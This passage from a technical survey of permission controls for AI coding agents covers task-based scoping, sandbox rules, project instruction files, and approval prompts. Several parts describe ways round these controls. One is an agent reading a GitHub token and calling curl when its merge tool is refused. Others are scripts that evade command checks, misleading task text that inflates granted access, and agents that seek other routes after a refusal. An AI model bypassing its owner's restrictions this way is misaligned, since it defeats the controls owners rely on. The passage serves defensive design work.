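SkillScope reached an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 human-labelled Skills, half of them over-privileged. F1 combines the share of over-privileged Skills it found with the share of its findings that were correct. Wu and colleagues then applied it to 68,312 Skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. In a separate test, the rewriting removed 88.56% of the excessive actions that had occurred, and every legitimate task still succeeded.

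The marketplace figure is less certain than the score suggests because, as with Tether's refusals, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged cases when most cases are harmless. A false-alarm rate of 2% would account for more than 1,200 of the 6,590. The definition also covers any unnecessary sensitive action, so the total isn't a count of malicious Skills. But the repository example doesn't depend on the estimate and is enough to show that no permanent permission set fits both tasks.

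### Permissions computed for each task

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can try to choose the permissions before the work starts. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as `database_read` or `email_send_external`.

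The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no company rule prohibits the resulting combination of permissions. Noyan trained a classifier with 355 million parameters on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received only six examples.

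| Result on 100 test tasks | Trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lost a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that got a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Average risk points of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Each permission is worth one to three risk points, and all 15 add up to 31. Compared with granting everything, the role limits alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the trained classifier raised this to 84.4%. The gap is good evidence that a role is a poor substitute for a task when deciding which permissions to grant. However, removing permissions that a task needs also raises the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

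Noyan decided before the experiments that the system should be deployed only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission. None of the tested settings met this standard. At a rate of 21%, about one task in five would fail or need a person to add a permission. The tasks also come from one invented company. The system chooses permissions before the agent has discovered anything, but an agent told to fix a failing test may learn only halfway through that the cause is in a database.

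The classifier also relies on text that an attacker may be able to influence, and a false task description leads it to grant too much access. When the classifier was bypassed, the company rules removed another 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points that three departments' roles allowed, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Choosing permissions by task doesn't make them finer, so a task that receives `email_send_external` can still send mail to anyone. Noyan calculated that deciding that permission with a fixed list instead of the classifier would reduce the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18%. Combining a coarse action chosen for the task with a precise rule for its riskiest use may therefore work better than either alone.

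### What a tool does once it runs

The main objection to all checks on tool calls is that they cover the request and not the code that carries it out. In ActPlane's benchmark, they largely failed on violations hidden in scripts and auxiliary files, and they have the same weakness with ordinary tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) deals with tools whose code does not match their description, and recommends running doubtful ones in a sandbox. In the Google Maps attack, the tool's name and arguments were what the user would expect, so a rule on arguments would have allowed the call. AgentBound's container blocked the connection.

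The objection is correct for tools that run on the owner's machine, especially a shell. The owner needs to run these tools in a sandbox as well as check the calls to them.

This argument is much weaker for remote services. GitHub merges a change on its own computers, where the owner can't attach an eBPF program. A kernel check on the agent's machine can allow or refuse the connection, but the tool's name and arguments are the best available description of what will happen. The owner also has to trust GitHub to carry out the request as described, whether or not an agent sends it.

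A coding agent usually has both a shell and remote tools, and the shell can let it bypass restrictions on the tools. Suppose the harness refuses calls to the merge tool, but the shell can read the GitHub token from an environment variable. The agent can then send the same request to GitHub with `curl`, and neither MCP hints nor rules on the merge tool's arguments apply. The token's scopes still apply, because GitHub checks them whichever program sends the request.

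A narrow token is therefore useful even when its scopes are coarser than the owner wants. Claude Code's placeholder for secrets wouldn't stop the agent from bypassing the tool, since its proxy inserts the real token into any request to an approved host, including one from `curl`. The owner would have to keep the token with the tool server, where the shell can't reach it, so that every merge goes through the tool whose arguments the harness checks.

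## Which rules people write, and what finer control costs

The owner of the example project can now write rules for the sandbox, the harness, the tool server and the access token. Any of these rules could be more precise, but the extra precision helps only if people want rules that need it and can write them correctly.

### What 64 projects tell their agents

Many projects keep instructions for agents in files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and these files are the best available evidence of which rules people want. In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected them from 64 active repositories, giving priority to recent projects that build AI agents. A language model divided the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one. Two other agents checked the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

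About 64% of the statements, or 1,361, are policies, which means that they require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest describe the project. Zheng and colleagues sorted the policies by what a check would have to examine:

| What the check examines | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
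| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as one command or file access | 29% | "Never modify upstream source code." |
| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The choice of sandbox actions matters mainly for the single-event policies. Rules about file contents need a linter, a program that examines source code, and a fixed set of actions can't express an order of events. So read, write, execute and remove by path can express at most about 29% of all the policies exactly. The true share must be lower, because the single-event group includes "Never push to main directly." The branch name is an argument, so the four actions could enforce that rule only by blocking Git or the network altogether. They can easily enforce the rule about upstream code, because the owner only has to withhold write on one folder.

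Rules about several events are only 16% of the total, but 81% of the repositories have at least one. The 16% may be an underestimate, because Zheng and colleagues put each rule in the first group in the table that fitted. A rule about both the contents of a file and the order of events would count under contents.

Even the rule about upstream code can't be enforced until someone finds out which folder holds that code. Of the 1,127 policies that a program could check, only 26.4% specify every command and path needed. Another 64.2% refer to something in the project, such as "the test suite", and 9.4% depend on the current task, for example on whether the user has given approval.

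The share of self-contained policies is even lower among the rules that a sandbox could enforce. Of the 520 policies about file contents, 42% are self-contained, or about 218. The other 80 or so of the 298 self-contained policies are about events, and they make up 13% of the 607 policies of that kind. A company that ships a sandbox therefore can't supply most of these rules as defaults, however many actions its policy language has, because somebody has to read the repository first.

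### Most of the translated rules concern commands

Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent translate all 607 event policies into ActPlane's rule language. Of the hooks in the translated rules, 60% check program starts and 37% check file writes. Network connections and cleanup operations (presumably deletions) each account for less than 1%.

If the single-event policies follow the same pattern, about 11% of all 1,361 policies are simple write rules that a path-based sandbox could enforce. This estimate is rough because the published figures for hooks also include policies about several events.

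Most of the translated rules therefore depend on execute, the action for which a path rule gives the least detail. If execute is a single action, an owner can enforce only the rules that ban a program outright. A check has to look at the command's arguments to distinguish committing or pushing from other uses of Git.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, saves permissions for shell commands. OpenCode shows the exact command when it asks for approval, but if the user chooses "always allow", it saves only the first few words as the permission. A dictionary of about 130 commands sets how many words it saves. For `git` it saves two, so choosing "always allow" for one `git commit` covers later commits but not `git push`. For `npm run` it saves three, because the third word names the script to run.

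A language model generated this dictionary, and a wrong number in it can change what the user has agreed to. If the dictionary counted only two words for `npm run`, permission to run one script would cover every script. OpenCode also has no operating-system sandbox behind these checks, so a script that calls Git can bypass them.

The survey gives less guidance on whether file permissions need more detail. If a project asked its agent only to add lines to a changelog, the translator would have to use `write`, because ActPlane has no append action. Some of the 37% may therefore come from people who, like the owner of `run.log`, wanted to allow only appending.

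### Project instructions and security settings

People write instruction files for an agent they expect to cooperate. In the translated rules, 66% of the clauses only notify the agent, 29% block an operation and 5% kill a process. People might remind a cooperative agent to run the tests, but few would think of telling it not to steal their SSH keys, so the near absence of network rules is weak evidence that they don't worry about leaks. Some projects do put security rules in these files, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with the controls built into the harness.

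*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a Claude Code settings file written for security in research projects. It allows every shell command and lists eleven exceptions. Six forbid reading or editing particular paths, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.bashrc`, and five block web access. An owner could achieve the purpose of all eleven with read and write permissions by path and a switch for network access.

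This is only one file, but it illustrates how the right vocabulary depends on what the rules are for. Instructions for cooperative agents will include many rules about commands and their order, while someone trying to contain an agent that may misbehave will start with the paths and connections it could misuse.

The same file also has gaps that are easy to overlook. It forbids reading `~/.env`, in the user's home folder, but its general read permission still covers a `.env` in the project folder. Its rules against `curl` and `wget` don't apply to a Python script that opens its own connection, so the ban on web access depends on the sandbox that the file also turns on.

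### The work behind a detailed policy

SELinux is the usual example of how much work a detailed policy takes. Sistla and colleagues write that the security community needed around five years to develop practical SELinux policies, though they give no source for this figure.

Much of that work can be shared, because a web server needs roughly the same access on every machine. Experts can write its policy once, and Linux distributions can ship it to everyone. In 2025, the distribution openSUSE Tumbleweed made SELinux the default for new installations in place of the simpler AppArmor. A project's own rules depend on its commands and folders, so its owner can't rely on outside experts in the same way.

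AppArmor is a Linux security module that controls programs by path. Its learning mode reduces the work of writing profiles. In this mode, AppArmor logs violations of a program's profile without preventing them, and an administrator can then generate a new profile from the log.

A learned profile permits what a program did during the recording, which may differ from what it should be allowed to do. If the agent emptied `run.log` while AppArmor was learning, the profile would include permission to write to the log. The profile would also lack access that the next task needs. This method suits a server that does the same job every day much better than an agent whose task changes every hour.

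Tether's 24-rule policy gives a more recent picture of the work. Seven rules cover local data flow, six protect system files, ten control the network and one controls administrator rights. Sistla and colleagues developed the policy in a loop:

1. A language model proposed a policy from a description of the environment and the safety goals.
2. The researchers ran the policy on recorded benchmark runs to find rules that needed improvement.
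3. They checked in Lean that the policy still had the seven safety properties they wanted.
4. They repeated these steps until the properties held and the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs.

The owner of an ordinary project could use the same method, but would first need a set of harmless and harmful runs to test against. After this work, most of Tether's mistaken refusals still came from the choice of files and hosts to protect.

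A longer list of actions can also turn one simple rule into several. In Tether, six actions can change a protected file: `write`, `create`, `delete`, `copy`, `concatenate` and `downloadNet`. The policy needs a separate rule for each, with nearly the same condition. With a single broad write action, one rule would be enough. Limiting the agent to declared hosts takes another five rules.

If *k* actions can cause an effect, a policy that allows actions by default needs *k* rules to prevent it, and forgetting one leaves the effect possible. Tether's proof that protected files stay unchanged would reveal such a mistake, because it would fail if any of the six rules were missing. SELinux's named groups of permissions address the same problem.

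### Rules that a language model writes

Language models have made writing rules much cheaper. Zheng and colleagues translated the 607 policies in 34 minutes for about $17, or $0.028 per policy. They estimate that a software engineer's time would cost about $11 per rule. All but two policies compiled on the first attempt.

The average repository in the survey has nine or ten policies that ActPlane could enforce. Translating them would cost about 27 cents with a model and a little over $100 with an engineer. Either amount is small for a company that relies on the project, so the harder problem is finding out whether the rules are right.

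A rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing. Two model-based agents checked all 607 translations and people reviewed 100 of them, but Zheng and colleagues report no error rate for the set. In the separate test of 38 rules translated by a different model, nearly all of ActPlane's false alarms came from overly broad rules.

Even a low error rate matters when a policy has many rules. If each rule is correct with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all *n* rules are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per rule, a policy with ten rules has about a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and a policy with 24 rules has about a 29% chance. The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real rate. Many errors would also do no harm.

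Models can also revise rules, but then someone has to keep up with the revisions. In ActPlane's test on 21 coding tasks, the agent that managed the rules submitted 110 changes during the work, about five per task. ActPlane doesn't require a person to approve each change, but a person who had to do so would face much the same burden as one who approved commands.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find permissions that are too generous. A language model translates a repository's rule into separate permissions, each naming an operation and a resource. In the paper's example, these are reading `artifact.tar`, running the copying program `scp` and connecting to one host. A tester can remove one permission at a time and see whether the task still succeeds. This gives an owner evidence of whether the rule is too broad, which compilation can't provide, but a permission may look unnecessary only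 because the test didn't include the task that needs it.

### Asking the user instead

A harness can avoid some of these problems by asking the user when an agent tries to do something that no rule covers. The user then sees the actual request before deciding. In practice, people get too many of these requests, which often include little information about what will happen.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, just as a path rule that allows execute would.

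Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe similar habits. They stopped reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore be a sign of fatigue, even when a harness treats it as a lasting preference.

The effect of experience is less clear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they prefer to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This can work for a bad edit, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already uploaded a password.

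Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission often or to let a language model decide, with little control for the user. In one test, they set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, and it still created an email draft without asking. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, to permanently revoke its access to a folder.

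Of the 21 research proposals, twelve reduce the user's work, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement at run time, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which they would need to do after discovering that a rule is wrong.

Users could also write rules about consequences instead of file actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day with an agent. The list of categories is as short as a list of file actions, but users can judge the consequences without knowing what a command does. The harness then has to work out which consequences a command would have.

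### How well software can predict a user's answer

Software could also learn to answer permission requests for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with 205 participants' decisions about sharing personal data with an assistant's tools. The study didn't cover file access, but participants had a similar task because they had to decide whether a request was necessary for the job.

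Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing, five of which included data that the tools didn't need. Nobody answered appropriately for every item, and only 18.7% answered appropriately for at least 90% of them. Participants shared too much much more often than they shared too little. When they thought an unnecessary item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that uses a person's earlier decisions and those of similar users. The baseline for its results is a program that approves everything, which would have been right 69.3% of the time because 5,244 of the participants' 7,563 decisions in the data set were approvals.

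| Method | Agreement with the user's decision | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 69.3% | 100% |
| Predictor without the user's earlier decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Predictor with earlier decisions | 85.1% | 100% |
| The same predictor, only when highly confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Without earlier decisions, the predictor agreed with users slightly less often than a program that always approves. With those decisions, it did much better, but it still approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. At the highest confidence level, it made fewer mistakes, but the user would have to answer about three-quarters of the requests.

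These figures also measure agreement with users, who often share more than a tool needs. A perfect predictor of their decisions would save them work, but it would often give the agent more access than it needs.

### A coarse rule that is right or a fine rule that is wrong

An owner who isn't sure that a fine rule is right can often enforce it together with a coarse one. The sandbox then permits an operation only if both rules permit it. Landlock's layers and Tether's required policies combine this way.

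Even if the fine rule is too permissive, the sandbox permits nothing outside *C*. For example, the owner of `run.log` may have to grant write access so that the tests can add their results. An extra rule against shortening the file might miss one way of shortening it, but the log would still be at least as safe as with write access alone.

This reasoning no longer holds if the owner relaxes the coarse rule because the fine one exists. A coarse rule can protect `.env` by turning off the network for every program that can read it. That also stops tests that need to log in to a server, so the owner might turn the network back on and rely on labels to stop leaks. If the labels miss one route, a password can leave the machine, which the coarse rule would have prevented. An owner should demand much better evidence for a fine rule that replaces a coarse refusal than for one that narrows an existing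 grant.

A fine rule that is too strict causes problems beyond the work it blocks. Each mistaken refusal can lead to another approval request, and users who get too many may approve everything, including operations that the coarse rule had correctly refused. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents also look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal, and the owner may have no rule that covers it.

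A notification is a reasonable start for a rule that nobody has tested much. If the rule about committing after tests is wrong, the agent gets an unnecessary reminder and the owner can correct the rule. A notification does not protect `.env`, because the password may already be on another server by the time the agent reads the notification.
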